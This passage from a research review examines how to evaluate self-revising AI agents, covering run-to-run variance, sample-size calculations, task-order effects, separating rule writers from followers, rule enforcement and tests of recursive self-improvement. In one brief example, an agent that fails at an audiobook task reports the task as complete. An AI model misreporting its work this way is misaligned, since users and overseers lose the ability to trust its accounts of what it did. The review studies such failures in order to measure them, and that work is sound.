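The self-revising agents also tended to vary more between runs. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation of each of two self-revising methods with the static agent's in 12 task groups. The self-revising agent's was larger in 17 of the 24 comparisons, and more than 50% larger in 11 of those. On GitLab, the best and worst of three runs differed by 4.4 points for the static agent and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

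The 17 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each standard deviation comes from only three runs and both methods are compared with the same 12 static figures. In further WebArena tests of ReasoningBank, variation increased in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about as expected by chance. Run-to-run variation was large with all three models, but revising may increase it only with some of them.

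The gains are smaller than in earlier work, partly because the static agent is better. The ReasoningBank paper reported an increase from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues' static agent scored 55.3% without any memory on a set of the same size. Their newer base model can't fully explain the smaller gains, because when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own agent program on all 812 tasks, ReasoningBank added 2.0 points rather than 7.2. The agent program, the choice of tasks and luck in the original test could also have contributed.

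### A sample-size calculation

Before an experiment, the experimenters should decide on the smallest gain worth detecting. Suppose they choose 1.5 points, and scores vary as much as they did on Ye and colleagues' 180 GitLab tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.98 for the static agent and 3.34 for the self-revising one. With N runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

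√((1.98² + 3.34²) ÷ N)

A test at the 5% level counts a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the experiment to pass that line 80% of the time, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting 1.5 points equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.98² + 3.34²) ÷ 1.5² ≈ 53

The experiment therefore needs 53 runs per arm, or 106 in total. Since the self-revising agent's results vary more, 37 static and 62 self-revising runs would work equally well, with seven fewer runs in total. With only three runs per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 6.3 points or more.

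Fifty-three runs per arm is probably too few. Ye and colleagues seem to have calculated their standard deviations by dividing by the number of runs, but an estimate from a sample should divide by one less. The static agent's three GitLab scores spanned 4.44 points, so by the usual formula their standard deviation can't be below 2.22. Correcting for this raises the requirement to 79 runs per arm.

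Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation. If run scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. After six runs per arm, the GitLab standard deviations were 1.5 and 2.8, which would reduce the requirement to 36 runs, or 43 with the same correction. Ten runs would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Experimenters can use a pilot of about that size to set the final number of runs, but they should then keep to that number, because adding runs until the result becomes significant produces too many false positives.

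The example also combines a gain measured on all 812 tasks with the variation on 180 of them, and scores on the full benchmark vary less. The six-run result (a gain of 1.4 points with p = 0.07) implies a standard error of about 0.67 points. At that level of variation, about ten runs per arm would be enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points. The observed gain on GitLab alone was 5.4 points, which about seven runs would be enough to detect. But GitLab had one of the largest gains of the six WebArena groups, so its true gain is probably smaller than the observed one.

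Repeating runs can be affordable. Ye and colleagues spent about $25 on one static run over all of WebArena, and they expected memory to add little to the cost. At that price, with two arms, ten runs per arm would cost around $500, and 53 per arm would cost around $2,650.

Other studies have reached similar numbers with the same kind of calculation:

| Source | What is compared | Difference (points) | Runs per arm |
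|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zeng and colleagues | Revising methods, spreadsheet tasks | 3.4 | 5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Revising methods, command-line tasks | 3.4 | 23 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Revising methods, command-line tasks | 1.2 | 181 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Static coding agents | 2.0 | 9 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Static coding agents | 1.0 | 36 |

The 3.4 points in Zeng and colleagues' calculation is the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor in 171 results from nine papers. Only 6 of those results averaged more than one run, and none included an estimate of the variation. In a simulation based on Zeng and colleagues' own runs, comparing four methods on the command-line tasks with one run each identified the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

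Three runs are also often too few. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents that use the same base model, with three runs per agent. When two agents had different average scores over all their runs, the one with the lower average still scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible three-run comparisons.

### How task order changes the result

All the WebArena results so far come from the benchmark's default order, which starts with easier tasks. Ye and colleagues plotted the static agent's success rate along three task sequences. In two of them, the rate started at around 75% and dropped below 40% after about 150 tasks, perhaps because the benchmark's creators began with simple tasks. A self-revising agent working in this order collects many of its first lessons from successful attempts.

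Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment in two random task orders, running each method three times in each order. The table shows the difference from the static agent's score in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Task order | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WebArena | Default | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| | First random order | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| | Second random order | −5.0 | −4.1 |
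| VisualWebArena | Default | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| | First random order | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| | Second random order | −2.0 | +1.5 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points in the default task order but lost an average of 4.5 points when the order was random. An experimenter who used only the default order might have recommended a method that lowers performance when tasks arrive at random. This doesn't always happen, as ReasoningBank's results on VisualWebArena show. With other base models on WebArena, ReasoningBank scored below the static agent in one random order, by 3.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 1.0 point with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

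Ye and colleagues compare results from all three orders with the same static scores, assuming that order doesn't matter to an agent that keeps nothing between tasks. That assumption holds only if every website returns to its starting state before each task. Running the static agent in the random orders too would have tested this.

Shuffling can also separate similar tasks that were close together, so the losses don't prove that self-revising agents need to start with easy tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, *LifeMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, scored 44.13 when similar tasks were grouped and 39.63 when tasks came in a random sequence. Holding back new experience until the agent had made five attempts at the same kind of task recovered 45% of the difference. Starting with hard tasks can also help. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), one memory method reached its highest success rate, 94%, when the tasks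 went from hard to easy, possibly because lessons from hard tasks also apply to easy ones.

Poor information about the tasks explains part of the loss on WebArena. Ye and colleagues found advice in the agents' notes that the agents could not follow. ReasoningBank's reviser didn't know that the agent could only use a browser, so it recommended writing code to query the websites directly. In another case, the agent was asked to "show me something" for teeth grinding. The agent gave medical advice instead of finding a mouth guard in the online shop, and after failing, it wrote a lesson about asking patients for more details.

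Ye and colleagues then gave the reviser the grading criteria and any error messages from the websites, and told it which kinds of advice to avoid. ReasoningBank's score rose by 2.9 points in the first random order and by 1.1 in the second. By their calculation, this closed 31% of the gap that shuffling had caused, but the agent still did worse than the static one in both orders. These changes may help less elsewhere, because the team wrote the list of advice to avoid after reading notes from the same benchmarks, and an agent in ordinary use rarely gets the grading criteria.

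### A new order for every run

Three runs in each of two random orders provide six runs but only two examples of a random order. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, provide figures that show why this matters. They tested an agent that learns when to consult its memory, using household tasks and five combinations of task order and model randomness. Task order contributed a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the model's randomness contributed 1.1. If these rough estimates are right, the standard error of an average over six runs depends on how many orders the runs use:

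| Design | Calculation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Six runs in one order | √(1.8² + 1.1² ÷ 6) | 1.9 |
| Three runs in each of two orders | √(1.8² ÷ 2 + 1.1² ÷ 6) | 1.3 |
| One run in each of six orders | √((1.8² + 1.1²) ÷ 6) | 0.9 |

The standard error here measures uncertainty about the agent's average score over all possible task orders. Six runs in one order estimate the score for that order well but provide almost no information about scores in other orders.

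*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) uses a fixed task order in most of its experiments because each new order requires rerunning the whole sequence, including every memory update and test. This adds computation for anyone who planned a single run, but experimenters who are already repeating the run can change the order each time without extra computation. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) runs a memory system on five shuffled task sequences, freezes the final memory after each one, and scores it on held-out tasks.

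Random orders don't suit every agent. A trading agent has to see the market in chronological order, so experimenters need to test it over several separate periods instead. If a company always gives its invoice agent simple invoices first, the experiment should do so too, and its result will apply only to companies that do the same. More runs can't make up for a narrow set of tasks, because even a hundred runs on the same 180 tasks give a precise answer only about those tasks.

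### What pairing the arms can save

Experimenters can give both arms the same task order in each repeat and analyse the differences within pairs. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the variance of a difference is

s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. With the GitLab figures and a correlation of 0.5, the requirement would fall from 53 runs per arm to 30.

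There is little reason to expect a static agent's score to correlate with the self-revising agent's across task orders. If the static agent is reset before every task, the order can't affect its score, so running both agents in the same order doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Pairing can still help if each repeat uses a different sample of tasks or a different trading period, because an easy sample or period raises both scores.

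Pairing runs by task order is more useful when both arms revise their rules, as in a comparison of real and uninformative feedback. Suppose both arms vary as much as Jiang and colleagues' agent, and each order helps or harms them equally. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points would then take about 32 runs per arm without pairing and 9 with it. This is the best case for pairing, because an order that gives good early lessons to an agent with real feedback may not help an agent with uninformative feedback.

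### How much changes when nothing has changed

Identical runs can differ by a statistically significant amount. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol three times with the same protocol on the same 54 simulated systems in ACED, the troubleshooting benchmark described earlier. The agent found and correctly explained a repair in 43% of the systems in the first run, 22% in the second and 31% in the third. Comparing the first two runs system by system gives p = 0.003. If the second run had tested a new set of rules, the experimenters might have reported that the rules caused a significant 20-point loss.

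The test uses the 54 systems as its sample, so it can show that two runs differ but not that two arms do. The second run's low score may be due to very bad luck or to something that affected the whole run, such as a change at the model's provider. Only more runs could help distinguish these explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less, scoring 17%, 17% and 19%.

An unusually good first run can also hide a benefit. Chen and colleagues compared each protocol change with the model's first run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43% when it could see its full history instead of only its own notes, exactly as in its first run. But it averaged 32% over the three runs with the unchanged protocol, so the full history might have helped by as much as 11 points.

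In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues measured false changes directly. Their training changes a model's weights rather than written rules, but the measurement problem is the same. When an untrained model answered each of 200 problems once per test, it seemed to learn 6 and forget 9. When the researchers instead used its success rate over 128 attempts at each problem, it seemed to learn none and forget one.

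The "expansion rate" is the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once in a later test. The untrained model's 7 apparent new abilities out of 25, described earlier, give a rate of 0.280. Over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the rate averaged 0.176 and reached 0.364. One form of self-training, in which a model learns from the majority answers among its own attempts, had rates of 0.364, 0.167 and 0.192 in three training runs, all within the untrained model's range.

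Xu and colleagues first tried to fix the measure by requiring two successes instead of one. This reduced the false rate to zero in the original comparison, but the rate was still 0.058 over all 110 comparisons. A single repeat of the control had therefore given a misleading estimate of the change to expect by chance.

A better solution was to pool 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts at each of 60 problems. They tested whether each problem's success rate was higher after training than in this pooled baseline, correcting for the number of problems tested. To check for false positives, they left out each untrained evaluation in turn and tested it as if it came from a trained model. The test found no improved problems in any of the 11 cases. It did find improvements in models trained on a stronger model's answers, on 36, 37 and 33 problems in three training runs.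 Majority-vote training improved 19 problems in its first run but only 4 in each of the other two, so a study with one training run could have greatly overestimated its effect.

The pooled baseline required no extra experiments because every arm of the study started with an evaluation of the same untrained model. Four evaluations were too few to estimate the false rate reliably, but nine gave nearly the same estimate as all 11.

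Tests of written rules can use the same method. Every run starts from R0, so testing the agent on the held-out tasks before the first revision measures the static agent again. Ten runs in each of four arms would provide 40 measurements, and the differences between them would show how large a gain can appear when the rules haven't changed.

Repeating the static arm measures only σ, because its rules are the same in every run. Experimenters also need to repeat the uninformative-feedback control to find out how far rules can drift by chance. If its runs finish between 4 points below and 4 points above the static agent, a single self-revising run that gains 3 points is no evidence that feedback helped.

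## Does a gain come from writing better rules or from following them?

A gain can come from either, and comparing a self-revising agent with a static one doesn't show which. In the largest experiment that varied the two separately, gains depended more on the model that followed the rules than on the model that wrote them. A smaller experiment found the opposite.

Suppose the invoice agent revises its rules for a month and does no better than the static agent. The reviser may have written poor rules, or it may have written a good one, such as "enter the purchase order number before submitting", that the agent didn't follow. Better feedback or a better reviser could fix only the first problem. *SkVM* (2026), which presents a system for adapting written procedures to different models, describes a third possibility, in which the model follows the procedure but lacks an ability that the procedure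 requires.

### Crossing writers with followers

Here, the writer is the model that writes the rules, and the follower is the base model that acts under them. One model often does both jobs. To separate them, experimenters can have several models write rules and several models follow each set:

1. One agent files a batch of invoices under R0, and the experimenters save its attempts and the feedback.
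2. Every writer reads this same record and writes its own rules, which the experimenters then freeze.
3. Every follower files the held-out invoices under each set of rules, and also under R0.

The R0 results give each follower its own static score. Without them, a model that was simply better at filing invoices would seem to be better at following rules. With invented scores for a weak and a strong model, the results might look like this:

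| Follower | Static | Weak model's rules | Strong model's rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak model | 50 | 52 (+2) | 54 (+4) |
| Strong model | 70 | 75 (+5) | 85 (+15) |

The writer effect is the average benefit of switching to the strong model's rules:

((4 − 2) + (15 − 5)) ÷ 2 = 6 points

The follower effect is the average difference between the two followers' gains under the same rules:

((5 − 2) + (15 − 4)) ÷ 2 = 7 points

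The interaction shows how much more the better rules are worth to the strong follower:

(15 − 5) − (4 − 2) = 8 points

If the experimenters had tested each model only with its own rules, they would have seen gains of 2 points for the weak model and 15 for the strong one. The 13-point difference is the sum of the writer and follower effects, but those two gains alone can't show how large each effect is. The full table shows that the weak model is worse at both following rules and writing them. It gains only 4 points even from good rules, and the strong model gains much less from the weak model's rules than from its own.

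Each writer should produce several sets of rules, since a single set may be unusually good or bad. It also helps to test rules written by a human expert. If a follower gains nothing from those, better writing is unlikely to help it. A model may not write the best rules for itself. In SEAR, GPT-5.6-sol did better with other models' libraries than with its own.

### Seven writers and six followers

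In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied writers and followers on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues from 12 Python projects, MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each require several calls to outside tools, and SkillsBench has 86 tasks from 11 fields. The writers mainly edited skills, which are written procedures that the follower must open before using. On MCP-Atlas, the writers could also edit the agent's general instructions and add to its memory.

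The experiment used online scoring, which means each batch of tasks was scored before the writer saw the attempts and revised the skills. Seven models wrote skills for three followers: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows each writer's average gain over the static agents, in percentage points.

| Writer | SWE-bench | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
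| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Stronger models did not consistently write better rules. Rules from the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked nearly as well as Opus 4.6's on SWE-bench and better on SkillsBench, but clearly worse on MCP-Atlas. The differences on SWE-bench are small enough to be due to chance.

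Followers differed much more. The next table shows six followers' static scores in percent, with their gains in brackets. Each gain is an average over three writers (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B). Lin and colleagues instead report each follower's gain with the best of the three, which favours lucky results.

| Follower | SWE-bench | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 (+4.3) | 3.6 (+0.2) | 0.0 (+4.3) |
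| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 (+17.9) | 25.0 (+1.6) | 4.7 (−0.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 (+12.7) | 28.0 (+4.0) | 0.0 (+6.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 (+0.3) | 42.4 (+0.9) | 5.8 (+12.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 (+2.7) | 54.0 (+2.7) | 24.4 (+0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 (+2.4) | 61.0 (+2.5) | 25.6 (+4.6) |

Averaging matters most for Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench. Its best gain was 2.4 points, but two of the three writers lowered its score.

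On SWE-bench, average gains vary by 2.3 points across writers and 17.6 across followers. On SkillsBench, the ranges are 3.1 and 12.8, although one task there is worth 1.2 points. On MCP-Atlas, the ranges are 3.0 and 3.8, so the choice of writer may matter about as much as the choice of follower.

Lin and colleagues recommend investing in the follower rather than the writer. One of their arguments is that the strongest follower, paired with its worst writer, beat the weakest of the three main followers, paired with its best writer, by 35.2 points on SWE-bench. But those two followers were 53.5 points apart before any revision, so this comparison mostly reflects general ability.

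### Why weak followers gained little

On SWE-bench, mid-strength models gained most. Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had less room to improve and that the weakest had trouble using the skills. They checked the second explanation on SkillsBench, where a separate model judged whether each model followed the skills it opened. Opus 4.6 opened at least one skill in 96% of its attempts and followed the guidance in 76% of those. Qwen3-235B opened skills just as often but followed them only 35% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 25% and 14%.

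In one task, Qwen3-32B chose the right skill but put the request to open it inside a longer command, which the program rejected. In another, it opened a skill for turning essays into an audiobook. The skill listed other methods in case the first failed. The first did fail, but the agent never tried the others and eventually reported that the task was complete.

The program around a model also affects whether the model opens its skills and how well it follows them. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with fixed skills in two coding-agent programs, Claude Code and Codex. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32% of attempts in Claude Code and 65% in Codex. GPT-5.5 opened it about 97% of the time in both, but when it did, its score for following the prescribed steps was 0.63 in Claude Code and only 0.49 in Codex. A follower effect is therefore specific to the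 combination of model and program.

### What similar writers can and cannot show

If seven writers produce similar gains, they may all have written good rules. The followers may also have paid little attention to the details, as in the earlier tests where damaged lessons worked about as well as intact ones. Or the writers may have given general advice that didn't depend on the feedback. Qwen3-235B gained between 14.3 and 19.3 points on SWE-bench whichever writer produced its skills, which is compatible with all three explanations. Testing a set of irrelevant rules and a writer that receives uninformative feedback would help distinguish them.

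In one published example, skills written by Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 gave the same five steps for a data-processing task. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on the task without a skill and 1.0 with either one. The steps included details such as a ten-minute time window, so both models had probably seen this task or a very similar one before writing the skills. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether either model could write rules for new kinds of task.

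The experiment also differs from the crossed design above in that each writer read the attempts of the follower it was paired with. Strong followers may have produced more useful records, so part of the follower effect could come from their writers having better evidence. Swapping frozen skills between followers would remove this difference.

*SkillCraft* (2026) swapped frozen skills between models. Four models each created skills for eight hard tasks, and all four then used every set. With Claude's skills, all four models succeeded on every task and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's skills, the change in token use ranged from an 18% reduction to a 48% increase. The paper concludes that which model creates a skill matters more than which model uses it.

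The disagreement with Lin and colleagues may come from the type of skill. In *SkillCraft*, a skill is code that calls a series of tools. The follower must choose the right skill and inputs, but the computer then carries out the steps exactly. A follower of written rules can misread or forget a step. *SkillCraft* also bases much of its conclusion on token savings, and eight tasks are too few to measure differences in success precisely.

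### One rule library, enforced in different ways

A study can also keep the rules fixed and change how the agent uses them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with an agent that learns from users' corrections, such as "clean up temporary files before finishing". A model turns each lasting correction into a rule and, where possible, prepares a check for it. In later tasks, the system selects the relevant rules and checks the agent's actions, files and replies against them. If it finds a violation, it can block an action or ask for a revision.

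In a preliminary test, researchers wrote rules by hand to match the preferences being tested, so badly written rules were an unlikely cause of failure. Across six models, agents satisfied 32% of 29 preference checks with no rules, 55% with all the rules in the prompt, and 54% with only the relevant rules. Adding explicit criteria and checking the agent's work against them raised the rate to 70%. The agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. All the preferences came from one user, so the exact percentages may not apply to others.

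In the main experiment, simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze the rules and tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of answers that broke at least one of the user's preferences, averaged over three simulated users.

| Tasks | Follower | No rules | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Checks before final repair | Full system |
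|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 36.8 | 34.7 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 44.1 | 39.2 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| Travel planning | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.5 |

On ClawArena, which tests agents in workspaces that change as they work, adding the rules as text reduced Luna's violations by 45.2 points, and selecting and enforcing the same rules reduced them by another 19.9. For Haiku, adding the text reduced violations by only 12.5 points, while selecting and enforcing the rules reduced them by 17.5. Much of Haiku's problem was that it didn't follow the rules, but someone who tested only the text might have concluded that the rules were poor.

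Comparisons between the models are less clear. Each model learned from corrections to its own behaviour, so their rule libraries differed. Results also varied widely between users. The standard deviation for Luna with all the rules as text was 18.8 points on ClawArena.

Enforcement gave the agent up to three extra chances per request to correct its work, and Zhou and colleagues did not match computation across methods. A fairer control would give the agent with plain text rules the same number of chances to revise, along with a general request to check its work. Breaking fewer rules also didn't make the agents better at the tasks. On ClawArena, Luna's task score was 77.2% with the full system and 77.4% with no rules.

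### Adding layers to a Battleship player

A self-revising agent may also owe its success to parts that have nothing to do with revising. Jeong and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, tested this with a version of the game Battleship in which the player can ask questions about hidden ships, and the answers are sometimes wrong. They built the player in four layers:

1. Belief tracking estimates where the ships are likely to be.
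2. Planning compares possible moves before choosing one.
3. Symbolic reflection uses fixed code to change the player's strategy settings when its predictions have been poor for several turns.
4. Model-based revision lets a language model propose such changes.

The first three layers don't call a language model. All revisions happen within a game, so this doesn't test lasting rules. Each version played 54 games.

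| Version | Games won | Win rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief tracking | 27 | 50.0 |
| Planning added | 40 | 74.1 |
| Reflection layer installed, revision off | 31 | 57.4 |
| Symbolic revision on | 30 | 55.6 |
| Model-based revision added | 29 | 53.7 |

Only planning increased wins. When the language model was added, it took part in 4.3% of turns, and the player won one game fewer than with symbolic revision alone. The player's targeting score rose by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier set of 18 games, the version with model-based revision won 11 and the version with revision off won 9, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The model was also small, with about 9 billion parameters.

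The drop from 40 wins to 31 happened before any revision. Installing the reflection layer also changed the rules for asking questions, and the player asked about 8 questions per game instead of about 12. Jeong and Son therefore don't attribute the drop to reflection itself.

### What a fixed order misses

The order in which researchers add layers affects how much credit each one gets, as in the earlier example with extra attempts and revising. In the Battleship study, a player that relied on a language model throughout won 77.8% of its games, about the same as the planning player without a language model. The model could evidently play well, but it had less to add once the code was planning. If the researchers had added the model first and planning last, the model might have received most of the credit.

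Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, avoided a fixed order by testing all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. For 16 of these combinations, Liu repeated the test ten times with Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require information from several documents. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Without reflection | With reflection | Change |
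|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tools | 0.233 | 0.193 | −0.040 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 | 0.220 | +0.005 |

Reflection hurt the simpler agent and made almost no difference to the other agent. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to an agent with tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, although that result comes from one run. A study that added reflection at only one point, to only one model, could have found a loss, no effect or a gain.

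Liu also found that adding up one fixed value per component explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations, and that allowing for interactions between pairs made predictions worse. This suggests that the order in which components are added often matters little. But tools account for much of that 92%, since agents with tools averaged 0.204 and agents without them 0.043, so the sum could fit well overall and still be wrong about a small component such as reflection.

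Testing every combination of four layers takes 16 arms. A smaller design with 10 arms tests the basic agent, the full agent, each layer alone, and the full agent with one layer removed at a time. Some of these arms may be impossible to run, because a reflection layer needs predictions to check. For the Battleship player, the most useful missing arm would add model-based revision directly to the planning version and leave its question rules unchanged.

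## Can such a comparison show that an agent is getting better at improving itself?

Comparing a self-revising agent with a static one can show that the rules have improved and, with the right controls, that feedback improved them. It can't by itself show that the agent has become better at revising. To test that, experimenters need to compare two agents that both revise their rules, only one of which can also change how it revises. The few published tests of this kind have mixed results.

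### Four claims

"Self-improvement" can refer to any of four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| The revised rules beat the initial ones | A static agent, and held-out tasks for both sets of rules |
| Feedback caused the gain | The two extra controls of the four-arm ladder |
| Gains continue over many revisions | Frozen copies of the rules from several points in each run, all tested on the same held-out tasks |
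| The agent gets better at revising | Two revising arms, one with a fixed reviser and one whose reviser can change |

The static agent helps only with the first two. To support the third, experimenters have to show, for example, that the rules after 20 revisions beat the rules after 10. If they measure both against the static agent on the same tasks, its score cancels out:

effect(20) − effect(10) = expected score under R(20) − expected score under R(10)

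The fourth claim is about the reviser, which the static agent doesn't have. A reviser can keep raising the agent's score without getting better at revising. If the invoice agent starts with ten faults and the reviser fixes one per round, the score rises for ten rounds, but the reviser is no more skilled in the last round than in the first.

Researchers often call the fourth claim recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for much less. *AREX* (2026) applies it to a research agent that refines a single answer or starts over. *POLARIS* (Kakade, Srivastava and Karande, 2026) applies it to an agent that repairs its own code, and compares the agent's task scores with those of other methods, which is evidence only for the first claim. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), whose system repeatedly revises a package of robot skills, is more careful and states that the model writing the package,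 that model's prompts and its way of diagnosing errors never change.

### Do the gains continue?

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the third claim on an agent that improves machine-learning code and other programs. Over eight days, a second agent proposed 99 rewrites of the first agent's code, and the system kept each rewrite that beat the best score so far. It kept seven, the last at step 85, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two more runs, it kept two and four rewrites.

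The best score so far can never fall, so noise alone would make it rise. The tests on four other benchmarks are better evidence. The versions from steps 47 and 85 both beat the initial agent on all four. But the step-85 version beat the step-47 version on only two, so it is unclear whether the second half of the run produced any general improvement.

An agent can also keep improving, but by less each round. In *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), six leading models revised their own prompts, memory and tools for three rounds, with the same budget in each round. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the average gain was 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third.

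### Why an accelerating score is not enough

Gains that grow with each revision do not by themselves show that the reviser is improving, because the way a test turns skill into a score can produce the same pattern. Suppose filing an invoice takes five steps, all of which must be correct, and each revision raises the agent's reliability at every step by 5 percentage points. As its reliability rises from 70% to 95%, the share of correct invoices rises from 17% to 24%, 33%, 44%, 59% and 77%. The first revision adds 7 points to the score and the fifth adds 18, although both raise reliability at each step by the same amount.

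A score near its ceiling has the opposite problem, because gains shrink even if each revision removes the same proportion of the remaining errors. An agent that starts at 60% and halves its errors with each revision goes to 80%, 90% and 95%, so its gains fall from 20 points to 5.

Changes during the run can also bend the curve. Later revisions would look better if the tasks got easier or if the budget let the reviser try more candidates. Using the same held-out tasks and the same budget for every revision rules out these two explanations, but it can't correct for the scale of the score. To correct for that, experimenters need to compare the reviser with another that starts from the same rules and takes the same test.

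### The fixed-reviser test

Let gain(U, R) be the expected rise in the held-out score after a set number of revisions by the revising procedure U, starting from the rules R. An agent has become better at revising if its updated procedure, U1, gains more than the original, U0, from the same rules:

gain(U1, R) − gain(U0, R) > 0

For the invoice agent, the test could run as follows.

1. Both arms start with R0 and the same reviser, U0. They get the same tasks and the same total budget.
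2. In the fixed arm, U0 makes every revision. In the other arm, the agent can also rewrite the reviser's instructions, using a record of which revisions helped. It might add the instruction "compare each rejected invoice with an accepted one from the same supplier".
3. After ten revisions, the experimenters save the updated reviser as U1.
4. They give U0 and U1 the same starting rules and new practice tasks, and allow no further changes to either reviser.
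5. After each new revision, they test a frozen copy of the rules on held-out tasks.

Steps 4 and 5 are necessary because the two arms soon have different rules. The arm with the better reviser might reach 90% first and then gain little per revision, while the other arm is still making easy gains from 70%.

The practice tasks in step 4 should also be of a different kind, such as expense claims. Otherwise, the updated reviser could contain the instruction "tell the agent to read every page", which is really a rule for filing invoices. The reviser would then raise the score quickly from R0 without being any better at learning from new errors.

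The controls from the four-arm ladder also apply here. Updating the reviser uses computation, so the fixed arm should be allowed the same amount for more revisions. Another arm could update its reviser from a shuffled record of which revisions helped, to help test whether a gain comes from the record itself or from general advice about revising that the model already knew.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

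*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment that included an arm with a fixed reviser. The system starts with one coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 iterations, the program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

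On SWE-bench, the initial agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best descendant 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the success rate started at 14.2% and reached 30.7%. In the control arm, the initial agent made every modification, however good its descendants became. The full system did better than this arm on both benchmarks. It also did better than an arm without an archive, in which each agent built only on the latest version.

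This is evidence that the modified agents were better at modifying code than the original. The result may not extend to other kinds of work. Coding was both the task and the means of revision, so any improvement in coding was likely to help with both. An agent that gets better at filing invoices doesn't necessarily get better at writing rules for filing them. The two arms also built up different archives, so the experiment compares two whole searches rather than two revisers starting from the same agent.

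### An agent that can edit its reviser

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the system to tasks other than coding. It combined the part that does the task and the part that revises it into one program, and the reviser can edit the whole program, including its own code. In one experiment, agents had to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median test scores over five runs of 100 iterations each.

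| Arm | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Fixed reviser | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Editable reviser | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

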